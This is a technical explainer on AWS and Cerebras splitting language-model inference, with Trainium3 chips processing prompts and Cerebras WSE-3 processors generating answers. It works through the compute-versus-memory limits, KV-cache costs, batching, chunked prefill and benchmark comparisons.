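# Splitting AI inference between Trainium3 and the Cerebras WSE-3 in Amazon Bedrock

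## What AWS and Cerebras announced, and how a language model answers a prompt

Inference means running a trained AI model to answer requests. With a language model, the hardware first processes the whole prompt, then generates the answer piece by piece. Usually the same chips do both. On 13 March 2026 Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, and the chip company Cerebras Systems announced a service that will use different hardware for each stage. Amazon's Trainium3 chips will process the prompt, and Cerebras's WSE-3 processors will generate the answer. Elastic Fabric Adapter (EFA), AWS's network interface for fast transfers between servers, will carry the intermediate results from the Trainium3 chips to the WSE-3 processors. Customers will use the service through Amazon Bedrock, where they already send prompts to models that AWS runs for them. In August 2026 Cerebras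 expected the Bedrock launch in the first quarter of 2027.

### The companies and the deal

AWS is the world's largest cloud provider, according to IEEE ComSoc's *AWS to deploy AI inference chips from Cerebras in its data centers*. It designs some of its own chips through Annapurna Labs, an Israeli startup that Amazon bought in 2015. Annapurna's line of AI chips, Trainium, is named for training, but Amazon now offers the chips for inference as well.

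Cerebras was founded in 2015 and is based in Sunnyvale, California. Chipmakers normally cut a silicon wafer into many chips, but Cerebras makes one processor the size of a wafer. The AWS deal uses the Wafer Scale Engine 3, or WSE-3. Cerebras sells each WSE-3 in its own water-cooled system, the CS-3, which is about the size of a mini-fridge, according to SiliconANGLE's *AWS will bring Cerebras’ wafer-size WSE-3 chip to its cloud platform* (2026). When the deal was announced, Cerebras was a private company worth $23.1 billion, with a $10 billion contract to supply OpenAI, according to Reuters' *Cerebras Systems, Amazon strike deal to offer Cerebras AI chips* (2026). Its shares now trade publicly, and they jumped on 1 December 2026, according to The News International's *NVIDIA and Cerebras team up on disaggregated AI inference for agents* (2026).

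Amazon calls Bedrock a "managed service for foundation models", meaning large general-purpose models. "Managed" means AWS chooses the machines, loads the models and keeps them running, while the customer only sends prompts and receives answers. Bedrock offers Amazon's own Nova models as well as models from other companies.

The announcement combined two plans. One was to install CS-3 systems in AWS data centers and run Nova and leading open-source models on them, and the other was to offer the split service. In the joint press release, Amazon (2026) described the split service first and added that open models and Nova would come to Cerebras hardware "later this year". In a blog post the same day, Cerebras (2026) started with the models on CS-3 systems and introduced the split design as a further collaboration. A CS-3 can run both stages by itself, so the arrival of Nova on Cerebras hardware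 would not prove that the split service had arrived too.

Neither company disclosed the size of the deal. According to the press release, the service would launch "in the next couple of months", but Amazon told Reuters to expect it in the second half of the year. IEEE ComSoc describes the partnership as multiyear and the product as premium. Andrew Feldman, Cerebras's chief executive, said, "If you want slow inference, there will be cheaper ways to go." Annapurna's co-founder Nafea Bshara said AWS would keep selling cheaper options that use Trainium alone.

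The two published copies of the press release differ on exclusivity. Amazon's copy describes the split service as "available exclusively through Amazon Bedrock". The same sentence has "available soon" instead in the copy that Cerebras (2026) posted for investors. Amazon later wrote in its first-quarter results that AWS was becoming "the only cloud provider to offer a solution like this".

The press release is also vague about which Trainium chip will be used. It almost always uses the name "Trainium" alone, and mentions "Trainium3" only in an aside about customer demand. Amazon told Reuters that its Trainium3 chips would handle the prompt and Cerebras's chips the output. It added in a written reply that "our Trainium3 program is just months away from running production workloads". That sentence probably refers to the pairing with Cerebras, since Amazon elsewhere describes Bedrock as already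 serving production workloads on Trainium3.

### From prompt to answer

Before a language model processes a prompt, software splits the text into tokens, which are often words or parts of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. The model consists of weights, which are numbers learned in training, arranged in layers. To process a token, the chip multiplies the token's numbers by the weights of the first layer, passes the result to the second, and continues through the last layer. The final result is a probability for every token that could come next.

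Take the prompt "Name the largest planet", and suppose that each word is one token. In every layer the chip computes three lists of numbers for each token: a query, a key and a value. The query of "planet" is compared with the keys of "Name", "the", "largest" and "planet" itself, and the comparison determines how much of each token's value goes into the result. For the token at position *i*, with query *q*, keys *k* and values *v*, the layer computes

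output(*i*) = Σ *a*(*i*,*j*) · *v*(*j*), summed over all positions *j* up to and including *i*,

where the shares *a*(*i*,*j*) grow with the match between *q*(*i*) and *k*(*j*) and add up to one. Engineers call this step attention.

The sum stops at position *i*, so a token's output depends only on that token and the ones before it. All four tokens of the prompt are available from the start, so within a layer the chip can compute all four queries, keys and values in one large multiplication, and then all four outputs. The layers still run in order, but within each one the chip doesn't have to finish with "Name" before it starts on "planet". This stage, which processes the whole prompt, is called prefill.

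Prefill produces the probabilities for the first token of the answer, and the software uses them to pick a token, say "Jupiter". The next token depends on that choice. After "Jupiter" the answer might end, whereas after "The" it would probably continue with "largest". The chip therefore cannot start on the second token until it has the first. In the next stage, called decode, the chip sends "Jupiter" through every layer to get a new set of probabilities, the software picks another token, and the process repeats until the answer is complete. Talpade (2026), in *Cerebras launches disaggregated inference*, calls this process autoregressive, meaning that each output becomes an input to the next step.

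Decode would waste a lot of computation without the KV cache, which stores the keys and values already computed. When "Jupiter" goes through a layer, its query needs the keys and values of all four prompt tokens. Those have not changed, since no token depends on a later one, so the machine can keep them in memory and add the key and value of each new token.

The cache greatly reduces the work needed for a long request. Suppose a model with 70 billion weights receives a prompt of 32,000 tokens and writes an answer of 1,000. With a cache, the chips process each token once, about 33,000 in all. Without one, they would have to process the whole text again for every new token, or about 32.5 million tokens in all. Even with a cache, the model must still generate the answer one token at a time. The 32,000 prompt tokens can go through the layers together, or in a few large groups, but the 1,000 output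 tokens need about 1,000 successive passes through the model. A dense model, by definition, uses all 70 billion weights in each of those passes.

### Running the stages together or apart

Aggregated inference runs prefill and decode on the same machines, while disaggregated inference runs them on separate ones. The split is possible because the KV cache holds the information about the prompt that decode requires, so a machine that has never processed the prompt can continue from the cache.

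Separating prefill from answer generation can help even when all the chips are identical. AWS's *Disaggregated Inference [BETA]*, a guide for developers who use Trainium, explains why. A shared machine generates answers for several users at once. When one answer ends, the scheduler starts a new request in its place, and all the other answers pause while the new prompt goes through prefill. In the guide's example, a machine handling eight requests at a time interrupts each of them seven times on average. When the two stages run on separate machines, each request waits once for its own cache to be transferred, and other users' prompts no longer interrupt it.

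Splitting the stages makes the system less flexible. A shared machine can spend its time on whichever stage needs it, but with separate groups, the slower group limits the whole system. In another of the guide's examples, the prefill machines can handle four requests a second and the decode machines two, so the system completes two. The right ratio of machines depends on the lengths of the prompts and answers, which change with the users. Cerebras therefore recommended the split arrangement for "large, stable workloads" and the aggregated one for customers with a changing mix. AWS and Cerebras plan to support both, and Cerebras expected most customers to want both and to direct each workload to whichever suits it.

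### One request through the split service

In Cerebras's outline, Trainium computes the KV cache and sends it over EFA to the WSE-3, which only decodes. AWS's *Tutorial* on splitting inference between groups of Trainium chips is the closest guide to the finer steps. The service with Cerebras may differ in detail, but it has to do the same tasks.

1. **The request arrives.** The customer's prompt reaches Bedrock, and a routing server assigns it to a prefill machine and a decode machine. In the Trainium-only version any prefill machine can work with any decode machine, so an operator can add machines to either group separately.

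2. **Trainium3 runs prefill.** The chips process the prompt's tokens together and leave the KV cache in their own memory. In the Trainium-only version the prefill server also picks one output token, because its software expects to produce something, and then discards it.

3. **The KV cache crosses EFA.** In AWS's software the decode server fetches the cache straight from the memory of the prefill chips, using a transfer library called NIXL, which AWS (2026) supports on all its EFA-equipped servers. The AWS developer guide adds that the prefill chips can start on the next prompt while the transfer is still going on.

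4. **The WSE-3 decodes.** Once the cache has arrived, the request joins the others that the processor is already answering, and the WSE-3 generates the tokens one by one. It needs its own copy of the model's weights for this, since every new token has to pass through every layer. The model is therefore present twice, once on each side of the network.

5. **The tokens return to the user.** They go back through the routing server as they appear, so the user sees the beginning of the answer while the WSE-3 is still working on the rest.

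By November 2026 Cerebras was running a system in its own cloud that divided the work the same way, with AMD graphics processors instead of Trainium. Talpade lists its software parts: a framework that routes requests, an engine for prefill, another for decode, and a program called KV Portal that moves the cache between them. AWS was among the partners with early access to the system.

The time to first token is how long a user waits between sending a prompt and seeing the answer begin. It includes prefill on Trainium3, the transfer, and the first step of decode. After that, the user notices only the generation speed, in tokens per second, which depends on the WSE-3. A very fast decode chip therefore helps a programmer waiting for several pages of code a great deal, but makes little difference to someone who sends a huge prompt and wants a one-word answer. Both companies put forward coding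 as the use for the service. Cerebras estimated that coding by AI agents, programs that carry out tasks in many steps, generates about 15 times as many tokens per query as ordinary chat.

### Three performance claims

The companies made three claims about performance in March 2026, about three different quantities.

David Brown, the AWS vice president in charge of computing and machine learning services, made the broadest claim. He said in the press release Amazon published that the result would be inference "an order of magnitude faster and higher performance than what's available today". An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, and "faster" seems to refer to generation speed for the individual user. Brown did not name a model or a competing system. Cerebras gave a similar ratio in its blog post, saying that its processor generates thousands of output tokens per second, while graphics processing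 units (GPUs), the chips that most AI services use, generate hundreds.

Cerebras promised "5x more high-speed token capacity in the same hardware footprint". Capacity is the total number of output tokens per second that a system delivers to all its users. If a group of machines serves 100 people at 1,000 tokens per second each, its capacity is 100,000 tokens per second. With five times that capacity, it could serve 500 people at the same speed. Cerebras later specified in *The GPU Is Being Split in Half* (26 March 2026) that it expected five times the token throughput of "an aggregated solution". SiliconANGLE, however, reported the figure as a fivefold increase in the speed at which models generate output.

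The third claim concerns memory bandwidth, the number of bytes a chip can read from its memory each second. According to the press release, the CS-3 has "thousands of times greater memory bandwidth than the fastest GPU". Two weeks later, Cerebras gave the WSE-3's bandwidth as 21 petabytes (21 million gigabytes) per second, roughly 1,000 to 2,000 times that of Nvidia's B200. This claim is about the Cerebras processor alone and doesn't depend on Trainium.

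## Why reading a prompt is limited by computation and writing an answer by memory

The usual case for giving the two stages different chips is that prefill is compute-bound and decode is memory-bound. Cerebras made this argument when it explained the AWS deal to developers. By this account, a chip spends its time calculating in prefill, so a higher calculation rate helps. In decode it spends most of its time waiting for data from memory, so faster memory helps. Arithmetic on one example shows why this is mostly right and where it is wrong.

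This section uses the same example as the previous one, in which a dense model with 70 billion weights receives a prompt of 32,000 tokens and writes an answer of 1,000. The model has 80 layers, and each layer stores eight keys and eight values per token. Each key or value is a list of 128 numbers. The example assumes that each weight takes up 8 bits, or one byte, so the model fills 70 GB.

### Calculations per byte

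To process a token, the chip multiplies each weight by a number and adds the product to a running total. That makes two calculations per weight per token, the rule that *Inference economics of language models* (2025) uses for dense models. A pass over *n* tokens therefore takes about 2 × 70 billion × *n* calculations. The chip reads the weights only once per pass, however large *n* is, because it can apply each weight to all the tokens before moving on to the next. Dividing the calculations by the bytes gives the arithmetic intensity:

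intensity = (2 × weights × *n*) / (weights × 1 byte) = 2*n* calculations per byte.

The intensity doesn't depend on the size of the model, which cancels out. With 8-bit weights, it is 64,000 operations per byte if the whole prompt goes through in one pass, and 2 for a single output token. Using 16-bit weights halves both figures and using 4-bit weights doubles them, so the ratio between them stays at 32,000.

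The formula leaves out attention. If the model has 64 query heads per layer, as Llama 3 70B does, attention adds roughly 30% to the calculations for this prompt. This doesn't change the comparison for prefill, but attention matters more for decode because the chip has to read the KV cache as well as the weights.

### Where each chip's limit lies

Whether an intensity of 2 or 64,000 counts as low or high depends on the chip. Engineers use the roofline model to decide. As Patel and Singh (2026), in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, present it, the highest rate a chip can reach is

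min(peak calculation rate, memory bandwidth × intensity).

The two terms are equal when the intensity is the peak rate divided by the bandwidth. At lower intensities the memory can't deliver data fast enough to keep the chip calculating, while at higher ones some of its bandwidth goes unused.

Manufacturers often quote a "sparse" peak rate, which a chip reaches only by skipping calculations on zeros. The lower, dense rate applies to ordinary inference. AWS's *Trainium3 Architecture* lists 2,517 trillion calculations per second at 8 bits (2.5 petaflops) and a memory bandwidth of 4.9 terabytes per second. Nvidia gives dense figures for Rubin, its current GPU, and for the older Blackwell Ultra.

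Cerebras advertises 125 petaflops for the WSE-3. *Cerebras — Faster Tokens Please* (Xie, Nanos and Kan, 2026) explains that this figure assumes the chip can skip seven out of eight calculations. The dense rate, with no calculations skipped, is 15.6 petaflops at either 16-bit or 8-bit precision. Cerebras publishes no dense figure in its marketing.

| Chip | Dense 8-bit peak (petaflops) | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | Threshold (calculations per byte) | Share of peak usable at intensity 2 |
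|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trainium3 | 2.5 | 4.9 | 514 | 0.4% |
| Nvidia Blackwell Ultra | 5 | 8 | 625 | 0.3% |
| Nvidia Rubin | 17.5 | 19.2 | 911 | 0.2% |
| Cerebras WSE-3 | 15.6 | 21,000 | 0.74 | 100% |

A second AWS guide puts Trainium3's bandwidth at 4.7 terabytes per second, which would raise its threshold to 536. The WSE-3's threshold is less certain. With the advertised 125 petaflops, it would be 6, and generating a single token would look memory-bound even on the wafer. The WSE-3's bandwidth figure is also uncertain because it seems to include writes. Belli and De Sensi (2026) programmed the WSE-3 for scientific simulations and report in *Stencil Computations on Cerebras Wafer-Scale Engine* that each of its 900,000 cores can do two 64-bit reads and one 64-bit write per clock cycle. At the nominal clock of 875 MHz, that comes to 18.9 petabytes per second in total and 12.6 for reads alone.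 With reads alone and the lower compute figure instead of the advertised one, the threshold is about 1.2, still under 2. Decode with 16-bit weights has an intensity of 1, so the wafer is close to balance with either bandwidth.

On Trainium3, the 32,000-token prompt is far above the threshold and a single output token is far below it. One chip can hold the whole model in its memory. At its peak rate, the chip needs 1.8 seconds to do the weight calculations for the prompt, but only 14 milliseconds to read the weights. For an output token, the calculations take less than 0.1 milliseconds, but reading the weights still takes 14 milliseconds.

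The table also shows the best reason to pair these two chips. In prefill, which is limited only by calculation rate, one WSE-3 matches about six Trainium3 chips and is slightly slower than one Rubin GPU. At an intensity of 2, its ceiling is about 1,600 times that of a Trainium3. A wafer processing prompts therefore uses almost none of its exceptional bandwidth. These ceilings are theoretical, and a 70 GB model doesn't even fit on one wafer, so nobody should expect answers 1,600 times faster. But the gap between six and 1,600 is so wide that even after large losses, the wafer would be much better suited to decode than to prefill.

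By this calculation, decode with 8-bit weights is compute-bound on the WSE-3 even for one user, so the rule that writing an answer is limited by memory does not strictly hold there. It does hold for chips such as Trainium3 and Nvidia's GPUs, which keep the model in HBM, stacked memory beside the processor.

### Serving many users at once

Serving one user at a time leaves most of the chip's computing capacity idle, so operators process the next token for many users together in a batch. With *B* users, the chip reads the weights once and applies them to *B* tokens, which raises the intensity of that work to 2*B*. It reaches the threshold at about 257 users on Trainium3 and about 456 on Rubin.

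The KV cache spoils this. Every user has a different conversation, so the chip has to read a separate cache for each one. Patel and Singh give the size of the cache as

2 × layers × key-value heads × head dimension × tokens × bytes per number,

where the first 2 stands for keys and values. With 16-bit numbers, the example needs 2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 32,000 × 2 bytes, or 10.5 GB per user. A second user adds another 10.5 GB to what the chip must read for each step, and so does a third. Each number in the cache serves eight queries from its own user's newest token and nobody else's. The intensity of attention is therefore about 8 in this model, for one user or a thousand.

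The table below shows the calculated effect on a single Trainium3 chip, assuming it reads memory at full speed and loses no time on anything else.

| Text so far, per user | Users | Weights read per step | Caches read per step | Generation speed per user (tokens/s) | Capacity (tokens/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 tokens | 1 | 70 GB | 0.3 GB | 70 | 70 |
| 1,000 tokens | 64 | 70 GB | 21 GB | 54 | 3,450 |
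| 32,000 tokens | 1 | 70 GB | 10.5 GB | 61 | 61 |
| 32,000 tokens | 8 | 70 GB | 84 GB | 32 | 255 |

With batching, 64 users can share the chip for short conversations, and each loses less than a quarter of the speed. At 32,000 tokens, eight users cut the speed in half and nearly fill the chip's memory. More chips would make room for more users, but with 64 users at this length, the caches would account for 91% of all data read, up from 13% with one user.

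Analyses of other models show the same pattern. *HiKV* (2026) estimated that, with long texts, the cache's share of Llama 3 8B's memory traffic rises from around 20% for one user to over 90% for 64. *Mind the Memory Gap* (2025) measured GPUs running large batches. Reads saturated the memory bandwidth only during attention, and the chip used less than 20% of its computing capacity for most of each step. Memory capacity can also run out before bandwidth does. *PipeMax* (2026) puts the caches of 512 users of Qwen3-32B, which has 32 billion weights, at about 133 GB, even with only 1,024 tokens per user.

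An operator therefore balances serving many answers slowly against serving a few quickly, and customers pay more for speed. Xie and colleagues report that Anthropic charged six times the normal price for a mode of its Claude Opus 4.6 model that promised 2.5 times the speed. Much higher bandwidth eases this tradeoff because the chip can read more caches in the same time. But the caches stay the same size, and SRAM, the on-chip memory that gives the WSE-3 its bandwidth, has much less room for them.

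### Models that use only some of their weights

Many large models are mixture-of-experts models rather than dense ones. Most of the weights in each layer belong to separate blocks called experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each token. DeepSeek-V3.2 uses eight of 256. This greatly reduces calculation, because the model does the two calculations per weight only for the active weights.

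It also makes batching much less effective, because different users' tokens go to different experts and so share fewer weights. In a batch of *B* tokens, each expert receives *B* × 8/256 on average. *FORGE* (2026) points out that a batch of 32 leaves each DeepSeek expert with a single token, which brings its arithmetic intensity back to 2. Bringing the average expert up to Trainium3's threshold would take more than 8,000 users.

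*MoE Expert Execution in Disaggregated LLM Serving* (2026) measured the effect on Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, which also chooses eight experts out of 256 for each token. A batch of 64 tokens needs about 169 experts, so batching cuts the expert weights read per token only threefold, compared with 64-fold for the weights of a dense model. The reduction would be even smaller with random routing, which would use about 222 experts for 64 tokens. Real routers send more tokens to some experts than to others. The busiest experts get enough tokens to use the chip well, while the rest stay memory-bound. In two recent models that *Sieve* (2026) examined, more than half the experts were still memory-bound at a batch of 256. In Mixtral, an earlier model with fewer, larger experts, almost none were memory-bound at a batch of 64.

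*The qs Inequality* (2026) describes a second penalty. All the experts have to stay in memory, whether or not a token uses them. This leaves less space for KV caches, which reduces the largest possible batch even though the model needs a larger one.

Mixture-of-experts models thus make high bandwidth more important in decode, but they also take up more of the WSE-3's limited memory.

### When a long prompt stalls everyone else

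On a shared machine, a new prompt also interrupts everyone else's answers, and this would happen even if both stages had the same intensity. According to AWS's developer guide, the software normally runs new prompts one at a time because a single prompt is enough to keep the chip busy. Suppose seven users of one Trainium3 chip are each receiving about 34 tokens per second when an eighth sends a 32,000-token prompt. The other seven receive nothing for at least 1.8 seconds, so each answer falls about 60 tokens behind. *A Controlled Experimental Evaluation of Configuration and Cache Architecture in LLM Serving* (Anwar and Keshvadi, 2026) calls this a generation stall, a term from earlier work.

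The usual remedy is chunked prefill. The software cuts the prompt into pieces, often of 2,048 tokens, and in each step the chip processes one piece along with the next token of every user who is waiting for an answer. *Decode-Latency Feedback Prefill* (2026) gives a simple approximation for the length of such a step:

step time ≈ decode time + prefill time for the piece + overhead.

In the example, decode for the seven users takes 29 milliseconds and a piece of 2,048 tokens takes 114, so each step lasts 143 milliseconds, ignoring overhead. The seven users get about 7 tokens per second for just over two seconds, which is slow but better than getting none. With pieces of 512 tokens, they would get 17 per second, but the new user would wait about 3.6 seconds for the first token. *FlashOffloading* (2026) found the same trade-off in tests with a 256,000-token prompt, where larger pieces shortened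 the wait because they used the chip's computing power better. Pieces of fewer than 257 tokens would be especially wasteful on Trainium3 because they fall below the threshold.

Chunking doesn't benefit the individual prompt, but it can still help the system as a whole by keeping the chip busier and shortening the queue. Anwar and Keshvadi compared two popular serving programs, vLLM and SGLang, on one small Nvidia GPU. On this hardware, SGLang chunked long prompts by default and the version of vLLM they tested did not. At the load where SGLang's lead in capacity was largest, turning on chunking in vLLM removed 78% of that lead.

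*Elastic KV Cache for LLM Serving* (2026) goes further and argues that chunking adds very little overhead. Even 280 users generating answers add only 280 tokens to a step with room for 8,192, or about 3%. This barely delays the person who sent the prompt, but the other users have to wait for the whole step before they get their next token. In the example, a piece of 8,192 tokens would take almost half a second, so the other users would each receive about two tokens per second.

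Chunking doesn't save memory either. According to *Token-Budget-Aware Pool Routing for Cost-Efficient LLM Inference* (2026), a 32,000-token request processed in chunks still reserves cache space for all 32,000 tokens from the start.

Running prefill and decode on separate machines removes the stall altogether. Cerebras says that research shows up to a 4.5-fold improvement in the slowest 5% of response times for AI agents, but it doesn't name the research or say whether the shared system used chunked prefill. A comparison with unchunked prefill would overstate the benefit of the split. Two groups of identical Trainium chips would also remove the stall, so the reason to buy a wafer for decode must be the difference in arithmetic intensity between the two phases.

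### Where the slogan fails

Reading a short prompt is limited by memory rather than computation. With 8-bit weights, this applies to prompts of fewer than 257 tokens on Trainium3 and fewer than about 456 on Rubin. On Trainium3, a 100-token prompt needs under 6 milliseconds of calculation but 14 milliseconds to read the weights, so its prefill takes about as long as one step of decode. An operator can avoid this by processing several short prompts together.

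Mixture-of-experts models need many more tokens per pass to be compute-bound. If each token uses eight of 256 experts, a pass must contain more than 8,000 tokens for the average expert to reach Trainium3's threshold. The full 32,000-token prompt is well above that, with 1,000 tokens per expert and an intensity of 2,000. A 2,048-token chunk gives each expert only 64 tokens, for an intensity of 128, so chunked prefill can turn compute-bound work into memory-bound work.

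Many long prompts contain little new text. An AI agent sends the same instructions and most of the same history with every request, and the machine can reuse the cache it has already computed for them. Anwar and Keshvadi cite a study of five agent and long-text workloads in which 85 to 97% of prompt tokens also appeared in another request. *Crossflow* (2026) concludes that a scheduler should use the number of uncached tokens rather than the length of the prompt.

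If 97% of the example's prompt is already in the cache, 960 tokens remain to be processed. Their weight calculations take about 53 milliseconds on Trainium3, compared with 1.8 seconds for the full prompt. Reading the weights takes only 14 milliseconds, so prefill is still compute-bound. It becomes memory-bound only when the uncached part is very short, such as a one-line follow-up.

Sending such a small job to another machine may not be worthwhile. *Prefill-decode disaggregation*, a guide from the AI software company Modular, says that short or mostly cached prompts are often faster to process on the decode machine itself. In Modular's tests, splitting the stages reduced performance by 20 to 30% when the workload was too small or the setup poorly tuned. Coding agents, the customers AWS and Cerebras most want, send prompts that a cache can shorten. AWS's own beta software for splitting inference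 between Trainium chips could not yet automatically reuse shared prompt openings.

When batches are very large, computation can limit part of the work of writing an answer. Once more than 257 users share a Trainium3 chip, the multiplications by the weights of a dense model become compute-bound. That many users fit only if their conversations are short, because at 1,000 tokens each, 257 caches and the weights would fill the chip's entire memory. Attention stays memory-bound, according to Patel and Singh, because its arithmetic intensity doesn't rise with the batch size.

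But model designers can give even attention a high intensity. *Step-3 is Large yet Affordable* (2025), by the Chinese AI company StepFun, calculates what several models read and compute for each output token after 32,000 tokens of text. Qwen3-32B, which handles attention much as the example does, reads 4.29 GB of cache and performs 16 calculations per byte. DeepSeek-V3 compresses its cache to 1.15 GB and performs about 512 calculations per byte, just under Trainium3's threshold of 514.

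## Processing the prompt on Trainium3

For prefill, Trainium3's compute speed matters more than its memory bandwidth, and its memory capacity determines how many KV caches it can hold.

### The chip and the server

A Trainium3 chip has eight cores. Each core has a matrix engine, which does the multiplications by the weights, and several smaller engines for other work. The matrix engine is a grid of 128 by 128 units running at 2.4 billion cycles per second. According to AWS's *Trainium3 Architecture Guide for NKI*, each unit does four 8-bit multiplications per cycle and adds up the results, which counts as eight calculations. This gives the chip's peak rate:

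8 cores × 128 × 128 units × 8 calculations × 2.4 billion cycles = 2,517 trillion calculations per second.

The press usually reports Trainium3's 8-bit speed, 2.52 petaflops. At 16 bits, AWS lists 0.671 petaflops. Going from 8 bits to 4 halves the memory a model needs but doesn't make the chip calculate faster. Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra goes from 5 petaflops at 8 bits to 15 at 4, according to Tom's Hardware, so Trainium3 compares worst with Nvidia on 4-bit models.

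8-bit numbers cover a small range, so a single very large value can force all the others in a list to be rounded to zero. Trainium3 limits this effect by giving every group of 32 numbers its own scale. Ron Diamant, Trainium's chief architect, said in a talk that separate circuits handle the scaling, so it takes no time from the engines that do the calculations (transcribed by Kazuya in *AWS re:Invent 2025*).

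The chip has 256 MiB of SRAM and 144 GiB (about 155 GB) of HBM. One layer of the 70-billion-weight example is 875 MB, more than three times what the SRAM can hold. The chip therefore has to load the weights from HBM in pieces while the matrix engines work on those already loaded.

AWS connects the chips in UltraServers of two sizes. The server figures here come from AWS's *Amazon EC2 Trn3 Architecture*, and the EFA figure for one chip is that chip's share of the total.

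| | One chip | Gen1 UltraServer | Gen2 UltraServer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trainium3 chips | 1 | 64 | 144 |
| Dense 8-bit peak (petaflops) | 2.5 | 161 | 362 |
| HBM capacity (GiB) | 144 | 9,216 | 20,736 |
| HBM bandwidth (TB/s) | 4.9 | 314 | 706 |
| EFA bandwidth (gigabits/s) | 200 | 12,800 | 28,800 |

Comparisons between Trainium3 and Nvidia hardware often confuse chips with servers. One Trainium3 chip has half the 8-bit compute rate of one Nvidia Blackwell Ultra GPU. The larger Trainium3 UltraServer matches the 8-bit rate of Nvidia's GB300 NVL72, which contains 72 Blackwell Ultra GPUs, because the UltraServer has twice as many chips. At 4 bits, the Nvidia system is three times as fast as the UltraServer.

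### Through the layers

Suppose AWS runs the example on sixteen chips, which make up one of the four servers in a Gen1 UltraServer. Each of the 32,000 tokens starts as a list of 8,192 numbers, and each chip holds a sixteenth of every layer's weights.

In the first layer, the matrix engines compute the queries, keys and values for all the tokens. The model has 64 query heads, so each chip handles four. It has eight key-value heads, so each pair of chips uses the same one. The chips write the keys and values to HBM, where this layer's part of the KV cache takes up 131 MB. They then compute attention and exchange results, because each chip has only part of the sum for every token. After the layer's remaining multiplications, they exchange results again, and the second layer begins.

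By the end of the 80th layer, the cache has grown to 10.5 GB. A single chip can write it to HBM in about 2 milliseconds, a small fraction of the time the calculations take. The final result for the last prompt token gives the probabilities for the first output token, and the cache is ready to be sent to the WSE-3.

### How long prefill takes

For a prompt of *n* tokens, the number of calculations is

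2 × weights × *n* + 2 × layers × query heads × head dimension × *n*².

The first term covers the weights. The second covers attention and grows with the square of the prompt length, because the chip compares every token with all the tokens before it. In the example, the terms are 4.48 and 1.34 quadrillion operations, or 5.82 quadrillion in total. One chip running at its peak 8-bit speed would need 2.3 seconds.

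No chip runs at its peak for a whole prompt. In the talk that Kazuya transcribed, Jonathan Gray of Anthropic described an attention program that used about 60% of the matrix engines' capacity on Trainium2 and over 90% on Trainium3. But this was only one part of a model, and a full prefill on sixteen chips also requires them to exchange data. *AWS Trainium3 Deep Dive* (Patel, Nishball and Chu, 2025) gives the link speed as 1.2 terabytes per second in each direction. With two exchanges per layer and 16-bit numbers, each chip sends about 157 GB, which takes 0.13 seconds. The calculations take 0.14 seconds at peak. If the chips calculated and exchanged data in turn, they would reach about 52% of their peak rate. They can do some of both at once, but other delays will offset part of that gain, so 50% is a reasonable assumption.

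| Prompt (tokens) | Already in cache | Weight calculations (quadrillions) | Attention (quadrillions) | Time on one chip | Time on sixteen chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | none | 1.12 | 0.08 | 0.96 s | 0.06 s |
| 32,000 | none | 4.48 | 1.34 | 4.6 s | 0.29 s |
| 128,000 | none | 17.9 | 21.5 | 31 s | 2.0 s |
| 32,000 | 97% | 0.13 | 0.08 | 0.17 s | 0.01 s |
| 128,000 | 97% | 0.54 | 1.27 | 1.4 s | 0.09 s |

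Prefill takes almost seven times as long when the prompt grows fourfold, from 32,000 to 128,000 tokens. Attention requires more computation than multiplying by the model's weights once the prompt exceeds about 107,000 tokens.

These times assume that attention also runs at 8 bits. The example stores its cache at 16 bits. If the chips also computed attention at 16 bits, the 32,000-token prompt would take 7.6 seconds on one chip and 0.47 seconds on sixteen. Attention would then take longer than multiplying by the weights, even though it accounts for less than a quarter of the calculations.

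Attention also needs exponentials, which the matrix engines can't compute. The chip takes one exponential per pair of tokens in every query head of every layer to work out how much of each token's value to use, or about 2.6 trillion for this prompt. Diamant said that speeding up the multiplications would have left the matrix engines waiting for this step, so AWS added an instruction that does it four times as fast. Based on the widths and clock speeds in AWS's guide, the exponentials should take one chip at least 0.53 seconds, compared with 2.1 seconds using the older instruction. The matrix engines also need 0.53 seconds at peak for their part of attention.

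### Reusing the start of a prompt

Prefix caching reuses cached keys and values when a prompt begins with the same tokens as an earlier one. The match must be unbroken from the first token, because changing one token changes the keys and values of the tokens after it.

With 97% of the example's prompt cached, the multiplications by the weights shrink 33-fold, but the total computation shrinks only 27-fold because the chip still has to compare the 960 new tokens with the whole prompt. For a 128,000-token prompt, the total shrinks 22-fold. The shortest times in the table are probably too low for sixteen chips, since the fixed delays in 160 exchanges take up a larger share of the time when there is less to calculate.

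An AI agent's next prompt usually contains its last answer. The WSE-3 computed the keys and values for that answer's 1,000 tokens, so Trainium3 has to compute them again unless the WSE-3 sends them back. Recomputing them on sixteen Trainium3 chips would take only about a hundredth of a second.

Prefix caching also takes up a lot of memory. After storing the weights, sixteen Trainium3 chips have room for about 230 caches of 32,000 tokens, or half that if both chips in each pair store the same keys and values. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) shows how much this capacity matters on Nvidia hardware. A server with B300 GPUs found 91% of the reusable text in HBM while serving 384 coding sessions at once. A server with the older B200, which has a third less HBM, found only 73% with 196 sessions and had to fetch almost 20% from slower memory.

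### Trainium3 in an agent benchmark

The research firm SemiAnalysis published its first results for Trainium3 on its AgentX benchmark in November 2026. The benchmark replays 393 sessions of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, according to SemiAnalysis' *AgentX Methodology and Datasets*. The median request has 142,000 input tokens and 444 output tokens. SemiAnalysis replaces the text with synthetic tokens but keeps the lengths, the timing and the repeated openings. It fills the caches before measuring for an hour.

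*AWS Challenger* (Chen, Shan and Gao, 2026) reports that Trainium3 delivered more per dollar than every other chip except Nvidia's Vera Rubin, at every generation speed. The test used GLM-5.2/5.3, a mixture-of-experts model with 744 billion weights, at 4 bits. *Amazon's Trainium3 Beats Nvidia's GB300 on Cost in New Agent Benchmark* (Faisal, 2026) lists Trainium3's lead per dollar over the GB300 at four speeds. SemiAnalysis estimates that an hour of use costs a large cloud company $1.05 for a Trainium3 and $2.31 for a GB300. The last column uses these costs to convert the lead per dollar into a comparison per chip.

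| Generation speed per user (tokens/s) | Trainium3 relative to GB300, per dollar | Trainium3 relative to GB300, per chip |
|---|---|---|
| about 140 | 1.98 | 0.90 |
| about 190 | 2.18 | 0.99 |
| about 250 | 2.28 | 1.04 |
| about 350 | 2.01 | 0.91 |

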